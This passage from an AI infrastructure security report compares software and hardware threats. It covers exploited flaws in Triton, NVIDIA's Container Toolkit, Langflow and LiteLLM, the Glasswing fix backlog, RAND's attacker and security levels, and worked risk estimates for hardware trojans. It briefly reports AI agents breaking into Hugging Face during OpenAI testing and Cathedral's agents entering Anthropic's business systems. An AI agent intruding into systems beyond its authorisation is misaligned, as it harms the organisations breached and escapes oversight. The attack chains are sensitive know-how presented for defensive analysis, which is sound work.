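The two methods also overlap, because attackers use flaws to steal passwords and keys. Attempts to steal them rose from about 1% of the exploitation on VulnCheck's decoys in January 2026 to between 25% and 35% in September and October, according to Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026). Medium-severity flaws made up only 6% of the flaws used in these thefts but 23% of the recorded attempts. Many of them let an attacker read files without running any code, so an operator who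 repairs only the highest-severity flaws would still leave attackers an easy way in.

Attackers have also begun to look for keys to AI companies' services. VulnCheck first saw this in May 2026 and has since recorded 1,756 attempts from 406 internet addresses. Attackers looked for OpenAI keys 1,085 times, Anthropic keys 778 times and Hugging Face keys 317 times, sometimes for several kinds at once. An OpenAI or Anthropic key normally lets a thief use a model at the victim's expense, but not copy its weights. The theft of a Hugging Face key can be more serious, because the key may give access to a company's private models.

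### How many exploited flaws are in the circuits

CISA does not sort its catalogue by type, as Eclypsium (2022) noted when it sorted an earlier version itself. The count here therefore uses the same rule as before, that a flaw is physical if it is in the circuit or in permanent boot code, but not if it is in firmware or a driver. A physical flaw counts even if an update can block access to it.

By this rule, one entry out of about 1,800 seems to qualify, CVE-2023-38606, the flaw behind the iPhone attack that used undocumented hardware controls. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, the attackers used hardware registers to bypass a layer of memory protection. Apple stopped the attack with a software update, but the registers are part of the chip. If the rule excluded every flaw that an update can block, the count would be zero.

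Qualcomm's CVE-2025-21479 is harder to classify than most. CISA describes it as unauthorised command execution in a "GPU micronode", according to Thrunt's *Qualcomm Multiple Chipsets Incorrect Authorization Vulnerability*. A micronode sounds like a circuit, but Qualcomm fixed the flaw by updating its graphics driver, so it counts as software here. Other entries for chip companies, including Intel, Arm and MediaTek, also appear to concern drivers or firmware. Public descriptions are often only a sentence long, so the count could be off by a few.

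Only one in 1,800 entries in CISA's catalogue is a physical flaw, but the share of attacks that use such flaws could be higher than 0.1%. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, a reasonable remedy, evidence of exploitation and some relevance to the US government. A trojan in a popular GPU could lack a reasonable remedy, since few owners could simply stop using the chip. The catalogue does include deliberate tampering, such as malicious code that somebody hid in an update program from the computer maker ASUS. MITRE's *2025 CWE MIHW Methodology* (2025) warns that data on hardware weaknesses is still scarce.

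Correcting for poor detection can change the physical share a lot. Suppose investigators notice and list 1 in 5 exploited software flaws but only 1 in 500 exploited circuit flaws. The catalogue would then represent about 9,000 software flaws and 500 circuit flaws, so the physical share would be about 5%. These detection rates are invented, and the result is very uncertain because the catalogue has only one physical entry. The catalogue is still useful evidence that attackers who get caught overwhelmingly use software.

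### Four cases in AI software

AI software still accounts for a small share of exploited flaws. About a third of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its catalogue in the first half of 2026 were in website management systems. But 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*, which combines CISA's entries with other confirmed cases, includes Ray and GPUStack, which distribute AI work across machines, and MLflow, which tracks experiments and models. It has no entries for NVIDIA or AMD, so NVIDIA's flaws are a good example of the difference between a serious flaw and an exploited one.

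**Triton** is NVIDIA's open-source server for running trained models and answering requests to them. In 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz combined three flaws in it. They sent an oversized request, and the error message revealed the name of a block of memory that Triton uses internally. Triton lets users share memory with it to save time, but it did not check whether a block belonged to the user. The researchers could therefore register the internal block as their own, read and change its contents, and eventually run code on the server.

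An attacker needed only a network connection to Triton, not a login. The attack could have exposed the models on the server and the data users sent to them, or let the attacker change the models' answers. Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a fix 81 days later, on 4 August.

**NVIDIA's Container Toolkit**, which gives containers access to the GPU, had a flaw that mattered most to cloud companies. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and many cloud companies use containers to keep customers on the same machine apart. When a container starts, part of the toolkit runs on the host with administrator rights. Wiz discovered that this part accepted a setting from the customer's container that names a code library to load first. With a three-line file, a customer could set up a container with a malicious library, which the toolkit would then run on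 the host with those rights.

An attack through the toolkit has much the same starting point and result as GPUBreach, the Rowhammer attack that takes over a host from a program on its GPU, but the attacker does not have to find weak memory cells. Wiz demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA announced the fix 59 days later, on 15 July. NVIDIA had fixed another container escape in September 2024, but researchers found that fix incomplete, and NVIDIA issued a second one in February 2025.

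**Langflow** is an open-source program for building AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen. Its function for checking users' Python code for mistakes ran parts of that code, and anyone who could reach the server could use it without logging in. An attacker could take over the server and steal any keys stored there. The security company Horizon3.ai reported the flaw in February 2025, and a fixed version came out on 31 March. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 5 May because attackers were using it on servers whose owners had not updated.

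Attackers have since become quicker to look for AI keys through such flaws. Help Net Security reports that they exploited older Langflow flaws for months before looking for keys, but started looking within a week with newer ones.

**LiteLLM** is a Python package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it. They had obtained the credentials to publish the package by compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when preparing new versions. One malicious version ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. It collected passwords, cloud keys and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers.

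The attackers did not need access to a victim's network because the victims installed the package themselves. A developer noticed the attack because a mistake in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory. The Python package site blocked the malicious versions within hours, but every victim still had to find and replace the stolen keys, which takes much longer.

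| Case | Access the attacker needed | What was at risk | Time to repair | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | Network connection, no login | Models, user data and answers | 81 days | None in the tracker |
| Container Toolkit | Permission to run a container | The whole host | 59 days until the announcement | None in the tracker |
| Langflow | Network connection, no login | The server and its stored keys | Over a month | Yes |
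| LiteLLM | None; the victim installed it | Passwords and keys | Hours for the package, longer for the keys | Yes |

For the first three, the measured time starts when researchers reported or demonstrated the flaw. The flaws already existed by then, and anyone who found them earlier could have used them.

### Break-ins at AI organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other break-ins have started with an outside supplier. The AI recruiting company Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the malicious LiteLLM versions. In November 2025, an intruder at Mixpanel, which analysed website use for OpenAI, copied the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's business users.

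Researchers at the security start-up Cathedral reported a similar weakness at Anthropic in October 2026. They said their AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion had not exposed model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it followed research standards.

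Cathedral and Anthropic agree that the agents got in, so the break-in is well established. How serious it was is less clear, because Cathedral gains publicity from a dramatic result and Anthropic has good reason to play it down. The case is evidence that business software can be a weak point even at a leading AI company. It does not show that an attacker who gets in through that software can reach the model weights, which a careful company would keep on separate systems.

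A list of known break-ins cannot give a reliable yearly rate, because companies do not notice every intrusion and do not have to announce every one they find. In early 2023, for example, an intruder read messages on an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but the public did not learn about it until the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024.

### Why finding flaws can outrun fixing them

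AI models are now very good at finding software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Claude Mythos models so they can look for flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic also scans open-source software and publishes some of the results in a ledger.

Someone has to confirm that each suspected flaw is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who then have to write and test a fix. Users then have to install the new version. A model can scan a thousand projects at once, but a small project may have only one or two maintainers, and a hasty fix could break programs that depend on it.

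Anthropic's figures for 2 November 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives them, show where the work piles up:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
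| Marked fixed | 217 |

Only 0.6% of the suspected flaws had been fixed, which reflects delays both in reporting flaws to maintainers and in fixing them. Anthropic said in October that it had found over 29,000 suspected flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Most had not reached a maintainer. Of those that had, about 4% were marked fixed.

Even 4% probably understates the share of reported flaws that have been fixed. The ledger recorded only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. At that pace, clearing the 4,866 open reports would take almost 50 years, which suggests that the ledger misses many fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results damning, but it counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger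 leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

Companies with paid staff can repair flaws much faster. Mozilla patched 271 flaws that Mythos found in version 150 of its Firefox browser, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. AI also speeds up repairs. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that suggests patches, fixed 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. But some open-source developers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

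Some of the reports waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor, and nine still needed assessment. Since 26 October his project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly. This saves work but also lets attackers read about those flaws before they are fixed.

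A backlog of secret reports is dangerous mainly if someone else finds the same flaws. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670 in under two months. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find and fix some flaws while the reports waited. If honest researchers can find the same flaws independently, attackers with similar models probably can too.

In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found by AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. Patrick Garrity, who did the analysis for VulnCheck, concluded that AI was helping defenders more than attackers. But his sample consists mostly of flaws that defenders reported. An attacker who used AI to find a flaw would keep it secret, and Google has confirmed one case in which attackers used an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

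Operators of AI clusters have a particular reason to delay the last step, installing the repair. Updating every machine can mean stopping a training job, which is slow to restart on the largest clusters. Operators may therefore wait for the next planned interruption, which gives attackers more time to use the flaw.

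## Comparing how likely each threat is

Records of past attacks are a poor guide to the chance of a hardware trojan, because nobody has publicly confirmed one in a production AI chip. The main alternative is to ask experts. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* rates 38 ways of stealing a model's weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff at leading AI companies.

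### Five levels of attacker

RAND grades attacks by operational capacity (OC), which combines the people, time, money and access behind an operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
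| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, some years ahead of public research | Years | Up to $1 billion | The strongest states, for their top priorities |

The levels describe individual operations, so the same intelligence agency might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimates that the strongest states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a few OC5 operations. Most companies will therefore never be the target of an OC5 operation, even if they could not withstand one.

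RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal gangs because a strong defence against either costs about the same. Insiders have little money, but their access to the company's systems makes up for it.

### What the scores measure

Each attack has a score from 1 to 5 for each level of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success, a 3 means 40% to 60%, and a 5 means more than 80%. These estimates take into account whether the victim has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

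RAND assumes that the victim is an average technology company with only widely available security products, plus any particular defence that the attack is meant to defeat. A leading AI company with better security should therefore be harder to attack than many of the scores suggest.

RAND (2024) also counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. A score of 5 therefore does not mean the attacker has an 80% chance of stealing the model.

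| Way in | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws the victim has not patched, although a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code that the victim builds into its own software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Services and equipment that the victim uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers with access to the victim's information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
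| Deliberate backdoors in encryption or login systems | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Breaking the physical protection of a secure device | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Hardware supply-chain attacks do not have their own row. They fall under services and equipment, which covers GPUs, printers and electrical wiring, but also operating systems, browsers and chat programs. RAND's examples include the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to network-management software, and the CIA's secret ownership of Crypto AG. An intelligence agency could get its score of 5 in this row through software suppliers alone, so the score does not mean it has more than an 80% chance of getting a trojan into a GPU.

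The row for deliberate backdoors, which has much lower scores, covers the systems that control access to data rather than chips in general, though it may seem closer to a designer backdoor. Depending on which row they chose, a reader of RAND's table could conclude that compromising a chip is either very feasible or nearly hopeless for the strongest states.

The scale is also too coarse for rare events. A score of 1 could mean a probability of 15% or one in a million, and that difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a defence.

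### Why a feasible attack may still be unlikely

The scores estimate the chance that an operation succeeds, not how often anybody tries. As an invented example, suppose 20 amateurs attack a company during a year, and each independently has a 5% chance of getting a useful foothold. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Suppose a top-priority state operation would succeed nine times in ten, but the company has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being targeted by one in a given year. The chance that the state gets in that year is then 0.09%. The amateurs are about 700 times as likely to get in, even though the state is far more capable.

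Most of the amateurs would try the same well-known flaws, so their attempts would not be independent. If the company had fixed those flaws, nearly all the attempts would fail. The example would also be very different for a laboratory that a hostile state has already made a priority target.

### Software and hardware supply chains

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, compares software and hardware supply chains more directly. It is about the theft of research ideas, but it uses the same five levels of attacker.

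The experts consulted thought software supply-chain attacks were feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. AI developers depend on large amounts of open-source code, and an attacker needs little money to publish a malicious package. One trick is to give it the same name as a company's internal package, so that the company's tools install it instead.

The experts thought hardware supply-chain attacks were much harder for attackers at OC1 and OC2. Such attacks require physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long presence on the ground, which most amateurs lack the resources for. The finding suggests that most attackers will use software, but it is much weaker evidence about criminal groups and states, and it does not show that the strongest attackers find hardware difficult.

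The ratings also rest on less evidence than a five-point scale implies. Of the twenty experts at the workshop behind them, three specialised in hardware security and one in supply-chain attacks. According to the description of the method, the experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined and converted to the five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that most experts considered an attack feasible, not that it would usually succeed. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about separating secret projects from each other.

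In the 2024 ratings, an amateur had at most a 20% chance of succeeding through third-party code the victim used. The 2026 report puts software supply-chain attacks within amateurs' reach. Part of the difference may be real, but ideas are also easier to steal than weights, because a few lines of code can reveal an idea, while a model's weights may fill terabytes. The change in how experts gave their ratings could also explain some of the difference.

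Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their report in July 2026, but the workshop took place in May 2025. AI models have since become much better at finding software flaws, so an attacker with $1,000 can probably do more now. AI does much less to help an amateur get into a chip factory, so the gap between software and hardware attacks has probably widened for weak attackers.

### Where the experts disagreed

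In the 2024 study, the experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, such as stealing passwords and exploiting known flaws. They disagreed much more about supply-chain attacks, physical break-ins and recruiting employees. They also disagreed more about attackers at OC4 and OC5 than about weaker ones. Expert opinion is therefore least reliable on state-planted trojans, the most important hardware threat, because they involve both the supply chain and a highly capable attacker.

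Experts at the 2026 workshop were similarly split. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was necessary or worth its cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered it essential against states. The intelligence specialists may know about operations that the others don't. They may also be used to protecting unusually attractive targets, which would make their advice less suitable for an ordinary company.

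### The argument for putting software first

The argument that software attacks are more likely is mainly about what attackers would choose. It has five premises:

1. Software attacks are cheaper to start.
2. Attackers can carry them out from a distance.
3. Attackers can use the same software attack against many victims.
4. Attackers can quickly change a software attack that stops working.
5. Attackers have little reason to use up a rare hardware capability while easier routes work.

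At a conference in 2019, the hardware security trainer Joe FitzPatrick asked why companies that had not prepared for $5 or $100 attacks were worrying about $1 million ones. The cheap attacks he described were also physical, such as plugging a small computer into a network port in a server room. But he concluded that "we have a bigger risk with software", according to Duo's *Scary Hardware Attacks Aren't the Biggest Risks*.

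Hardware attacks do not always cost more than software attacks, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues price a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, at $10,000 to $2.5 million. Some of the hardware attacks that Huang priced fall within that range, and a criminal group at OC3 could afford them. Hardware attacks are clearly more expensive only when compared with the cheapest software attacks, such as using a stolen password or an unpatched flaw.

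Microsoft's *Guarding against supply chain attacks* (2020) describes two ways of tampering with hardware. In interdiction, saboteurs alter a shipment in transit, as the NSA did, and must send it on before the delay arouses suspicion. In seeding, they alter the hardware at the factory, which is harder and may require them to pose as government officials, or bribe or threaten an employee. A software attacker can avoid these risks by working from a country that will not arrest or extradite hackers.

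The premise is much weaker for a state that controls a factory or shipping route. RAND also points out that a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals to enter a poorly protected building, with almost no risk to itself.

A working software exploit can be copied and reused with almost no effort, and the malicious versions of LiteLLM affected thousands of companies. Physical tampering usually reaches far fewer victims. Microsoft says hardware attackers typically alter a handful of components or devices rather than a whole batch. A trojan in a foundry's masks is an exception, because it is reproduced in every chip made with them.

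**Adaptation.** A software attacker whose method stops working can try another the same day, but a trojan's designer cannot change the circuit once the factory has made the chip. Even with the programmable trojan of Warnecke and colleagues, an attacker can change only the replacement weights. Of the five premises, this one has the fewest exceptions.

If someone exposes a hardware trojan, other victims may learn where to look, and the attacker may lose access to all of them. An intelligence agency therefore has good reason to save such a capability for a target it cannot reach otherwise. The security company IOActive (2025) says sophisticated attackers look for the easiest way in that is also the hardest to trace back to them. The easiest way in is usually through software. It is less clear whether software or hardware attacks are harder to trace. Few organisations could insert a hardware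 trojan, which narrows the list of suspects, but the victim might mistake its effects for an ordinary fault.

The last premise holds only as long as easier attacks still work, so a company can make it false by defending well against them.

### A worked ranking

Suppose an operator wants to compare the chance that a hardware trojan will secretly corrupt its model in the next year with the chance that a software attack will. The following probabilities are invented.

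| What must happen | Probability, given the conditions above it |
|---|---|
| An attacker gets access to the design or manufacture of the operator's chips | 0.01 |
| The trojan fits the model that the operator runs | 0.3 |
| Nobody detects it before it does harm | 0.5 |
| The attacker prefers it to easier routes | 0.1 |

The yearly risk from a trojan is

0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00015

or about 1 in 6,700. Suppose the yearly risk from software attacks is 0.1, or 1 in 10. The software risk is then nearly 670 times as high.

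The ranking of software attacks above hardware trojans is more reliable than the estimates themselves. If every trojan probability were tripled, capped at 1, the risk would be 0.03 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.0081. If each were divided by three, the risk would be about 2 in a million. The highest estimate is more than 4,000 times the lowest, so the trojan figure is unreliable, but even the highest is only about a twelfth of the software risk.

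The software figure could also be too high. A fair comparison has to use the probability that each attack causes the same harm. A rate of 1 in 10 might be reasonable for getting into a company's network, but an intruder there may never reach the model. If only 1 intruder in 20 does, the risk falls to 0.005, which is much closer to the trojan risk but still 33 times as high.

Accidental failures are far more common than either attack. At the rate in the Llama 3 log, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have about 2,800 unexpected interruptions a year, though a crash usually does far less damage than a corrupted model.

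One way to compare them is to ask how costly an attack would have to be to match the expected loss from crashes:

- A software attack would have to cost 2,800 / 0.1 = 28,000 times as much as one crash.
- A trojan would have to cost 2,800 / 0.00015, or almost 19 million times as much.

Each crash costs about $8,200 if it wastes 15 minutes on all 16,384 GPUs, at an invented price of $2 per GPU-hour. To matter as much as the crashes, the software attack would have to cause roughly $230 million in damage, which is conceivable for a large AI company. The trojan would have to cause about $150 billion. On these numbers, crashes deserve much more of an ordinary operator's attention than trojans do.

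### When the ranking reverses

Now suppose the operator reduces its software risk from 0.1 to 0.001. A determined attacker can no longer count on an easier route, so the last trojan probability rises from 0.1 to 1. The trojan risk becomes

0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.0015

and the trojan is now one and a half times as likely as a software attack. Neither change is enough alone:

| Yearly software risk | Attacker prefers the trojan 1 time in 10 | Attacker always prefers the trojan |
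|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Software 667 times as likely | Software 67 times as likely |
| 0.001 | Software about 7 times as likely | Trojan 1.5 times as likely |

Improving the software would still have been the right decision, because the combined risk falls fortyfold, from about 0.1 to 0.0025, even though the trojan risk itself rises tenfold. The reversal affects only where the operator should spend money next.

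Few operators are likely to reach such a low software risk. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes what an attempt might involve. It proposes data centres purpose-built to run models securely despite threats from the most advanced states. They would have as few features as possible, strict separation between parts of the system, and data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that critical components meet their specifications.

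These centres would also have limited connections, software that rarely changes and tightly restricted physical access. RAND accepts that this makes them unsuitable for general use and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An ordinary chatbot company could not work this way, so it will probably remain in the top row of the table.

Hardware attacks have advantages against a target that does work this way. Slides from Securing Hardware (2018), where FitzPatrick teaches, list reasons an attacker might choose hardware, including that a system is cut off from other networks, that a network is heavily monitored, or that nobody can patch the flaw. The slides also contrast an implant aimed at one target with a software campaign that has to pass through several systems. Each system gives the defender another chance to stop the intruder. Microsoft adds that successful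 tampering can provide long-term access that is very hard to detect and remove.

An attacker who is blocked from using software will not necessarily target the chips, though. IOActive argues that when an organisation is better protected, its suppliers become more attractive targets, but those suppliers may have software flaws too. In an attack discovered in 2024, somebody tried to compromise XZ Utils, an open-source compression library, to undermine OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins.

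An attacker could also work through people. RAND gives bribery, extortion and placing an agent among a company's job candidates a score of 5 for the strongest states. If an attacker had a 1 in 100 chance of corrupting the model through an employee, that risk would be almost seven times the trojan risk, even after the reversal. The last probability reaches 1 only if the trojan beats every other route, including employees as well as software.

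Better software could also make some trojans less likely, such as the programmable trojan, which needs someone to load its weights after delivery. If that person would normally break in through software, a hundredfold reduction in successful break-ins would greatly reduce the chance that the trojan fits the model. In the example, if that probability fell from 0.3 to 0.03, the trojan risk would again be only 0.00015. The reversal is more convincing for trojans that need no help after delivery, such as those that make the arithmetic less reliable.

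### The attacks nobody counts

The most serious objection to the software-first argument is that the best hardware attacks may be secret. According to RAND, most operations by advanced attackers continue for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they know about never become public. RAND concludes that estimates based only on detected operations will be systematically too low.

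RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants. These figures give some evidence of the scale of secret work, but the implants were both physical and digital, so they do not show what share of secret attacks use hardware.

Secrecy hides software attacks as well as hardware ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, on average, 6.9 years pass between an exploit developer discovering a zero-day and someone else publicly disclosing it. Some hardware attacks stay secret for just as long. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a wooden carving with a listening device inside, which the Americans did not find until 1952. One case cannot establish an average, but the comparison shows why an analyst should correct both counts for undetected attacks, not just raise the hardware count.

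In the worked example, undercounting could affect both the 1% chance that an attacker has access to the chips and the 10% chance that it prefers a trojan. Their product is 0.001. For the trojan risk to overtake a software risk of 0.1, that product would have to exceed two-thirds, so each probability would also have to exceed two-thirds. Even guaranteed access would raise the trojan risk only to 0.015 if the chance of preferring a trojan stayed at 10%.

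This reply works for an ordinary company but not for a very well-defended one. If the software risk is 0.001, the product has to exceed only 0.0067, and a 2% chance of access with a 50% chance of preferring the trojan gives 0.01. No public data can rule out such values for a state attacking a top-priority target, so the operator has to rely on judgement.

### Capabilities that states have already paid for

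FitzPatrick's price comparison assumes that an attacker pays the full cost of each attack. RAND objects that states develop capabilities once and use them many times, so later attacks can cost much less than the first. In an invented example, an agency spends $1 million on an implant and a team to install it, then uses them against 50 targets at an additional $10,000 each. The average cost is $30,000 per target, but attacking a fifty-first would cost only another $10,000.

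This is a good objection to the premise about cost, because a state that already employs people to intercept shipments does not need much more money to open another box. However, states also reuse software capabilities, usually at even lower cost, because they can send a copy of an exploit anywhere. Hardware is harder to reuse, since an implant made for one circuit board may not fit the next model, and somebody might examine any of the altered machines.

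The objection is strongest when the state has power over a company that designs, makes or ships the chips. The state may then have access almost by default, which also weakens the premise about distance. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. An organisation is harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services are willing to act against it. But such a state might have easier options than a trojan, like demanding the weights directly or ordering the chip's designer to sign malicious firmware.

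### Probabilities that move together

Multiplying four small probabilities can make almost any threat look unlikely, and analysts often estimate each probability as if it were independent of the others.

An agency that spends years getting into a foundry in order to attack one laboratory will probably study that laboratory's models. It will also design the trojan to pass the expected tests, and it will want to use what it has paid for. Suppose that, once such an agency has access, the trojan has a 0.8 chance of fitting the model, a 0.9 chance of staying hidden and a 0.5 chance of being the preferred route. The risk becomes

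0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0036

or 24 times the original estimate. The objection is therefore correct, and an operator should redo the calculation for each kind of attacker instead of using one set of averages.

But a software risk of 0.1 is still about 28 times as high. For most operators, the dependence changes the size of the trojan risk but not its rank. The dependence matters much more for a laboratory with a software risk of 0.001, because there the trojan would be the more likely threat even if the agency preferred it only half the time.

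The chance of access may also depend on the target. A foundry worker who would not alter chips for a criminal might do so under pressure from a government. Using the same 0.01 chance of access for a toy company and a military laboratory would leave out the main difference between them.

### One chip design and many users

Many AI companies use the same few GPU models, so one successful trojan could affect all of them. The chance of a trojan affecting a single company would not show how serious the threat is.

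Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 0.015% chance of being affected by a trojan in a given year. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one company was affected would be about 14%, and usually only one would be. If all the risk came from a single trojan in a shared chip, the chance of any company being affected would be only 0.015%, but all 1,000 would be affected together. The average number of affected companies per year is 0.15 in both cases. An individual company might not care about the difference, but a government should, because it could lose much of its computing capacity at once.

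A widely used chip is also a more valuable target, so the chance that somebody tries to alter it may be higher.

More users may make a trojan easier to discover, since any of the altered chips could reveal it. This helps less if the trojan reacts only to one company's data, because everyone else's chips would behave normally.

Companies use the same software as well as the same chips. The SolarWinds attack affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and several US government departments through a single supplier. Sharing a chip is therefore not enough to make an attack through hardware more likely than one through software.

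A hardware trojan does make recovery much harder. Microsoft notes that budgets rarely allow for replacing compromised hardware early on a large scale. If every recent GPU of one model had a trojan, all their owners would need replacements at once, and factories could not produce them quickly. This part of the objection has no good reply, but it concerns how much damage a trojan could do, not how likely one is.

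## Deciding which threat to defend against first

After estimating how likely each threat is, an operator still has to weigh the damage it could do against the cost of preventing it, because a likely threat may do little damage while an unlikely one may do ruinous damage that takes months to repair.

### Likelihood, damage and the price of a defence

A hypothetical company owns 1,000 accelerators and loses $100,000 for every day it can't use them. An attack through a firmware flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of stopping the machines in a given year, and installing clean firmware takes two days. A bad circuit has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping them, but the company would have to spend $30 million on new chips and wait 180 days for delivery.

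| Threat | Yearly chance | Damage | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware attack | 1 in 10 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Bad circuit | 1 in 1,000 | $48 million | $48,000 |

The firmware attack is 100 times as likely, but the bad circuit has more than twice the expected loss. The company should still not automatically start with the chips, because some defences are much better value than others:

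value per dollar = expected loss avoided / cost of the defence

| Defence | Yearly cost | Expected loss avoided | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster firmware updates, which halve the chance of an attack | $5,000 | $10,000 | $2.00 |
| Imaging sample chips before purchase, which catches half of the bad circuits | $500,000 | $24,000 | $0.05 |
| A contract for replacement chips within 30 days | $6,000 | $15,000 | $2.50 |

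The contract for replacement chips is the best value, although it addresses the less likely threat and only shortens the outage. It would be worth much less if every owner of that chip needed replacements at once.

### Patching a program or replacing a fleet

A software maker can send the same patch to a million machines for almost nothing, and the owner mainly has to test it and restart the machines. RAND therefore sets short deadlines. A company with moderate security should install security updates on production systems within 21 days, and one that expects attacks from criminal gangs should install critical updates within seven days. Both deadlines also cover firmware and microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor.

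Replacing chips is much slower and more expensive than fixing software. In 1994 Intel offered to replace Pentium processors that made small errors when dividing certain numbers, and it set aside $475 million to cover the cost. A company with a fleet of defective accelerators would have to wait for new ones, install and test them, and make sure they did not have the same defect.

Some hardware flaws can be mitigated without replacing the hardware. Operating-system updates blocked Meltdown, though they reduced speed somewhat. But a workaround is not always possible. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the way its current server processors encrypt memory, which has a weakness that matters for attestation.

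The order in which to tackle threats also depends on how long each defence takes to prepare. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out that designers must include security features before tapeout, when they send the finished chip design to the factory. If a laboratory needs a better-protected accelerator in January 2029 and development takes three years, it should have told the chip maker by January 2026, while it could require stronger logins within weeks. The laboratory may therefore have to start on the hardware first, even if stolen passwords are the more urgent threat.

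### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each is the protection a company needs against attackers at the matching level of RAND's attacker capacity scale, OC1 to OC5, so SL3 should stop most OC3 attacks. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Should stop | Main hardware measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
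| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern devices that can check their own start-up software | No set number |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Firmware updates within 21 days; a record of every device on the network | No set number |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Reviewed suppliers; no sharing of machines that hold weights | 2 |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Audited and validated hardware; encrypted memory; physical limits on outgoing data | 4 |
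| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Very few permitted suppliers; formal verification of key parts | 8 |

At SL3, the company checks its suppliers' reputations and avoids those accused of espionage. This is fairly cheap, but it cannot reveal a trojan that someone added without the supplier's knowledge.

At SL4 the company must have the source code of its hardware audited and the hardware validated as secure, because a good reputation is no longer enough. In 2024 RAND called GPUs and network cards "a particularly large gap". An AI company cannot close that gap alone, because chip makers must open their designs and firmware to auditors.

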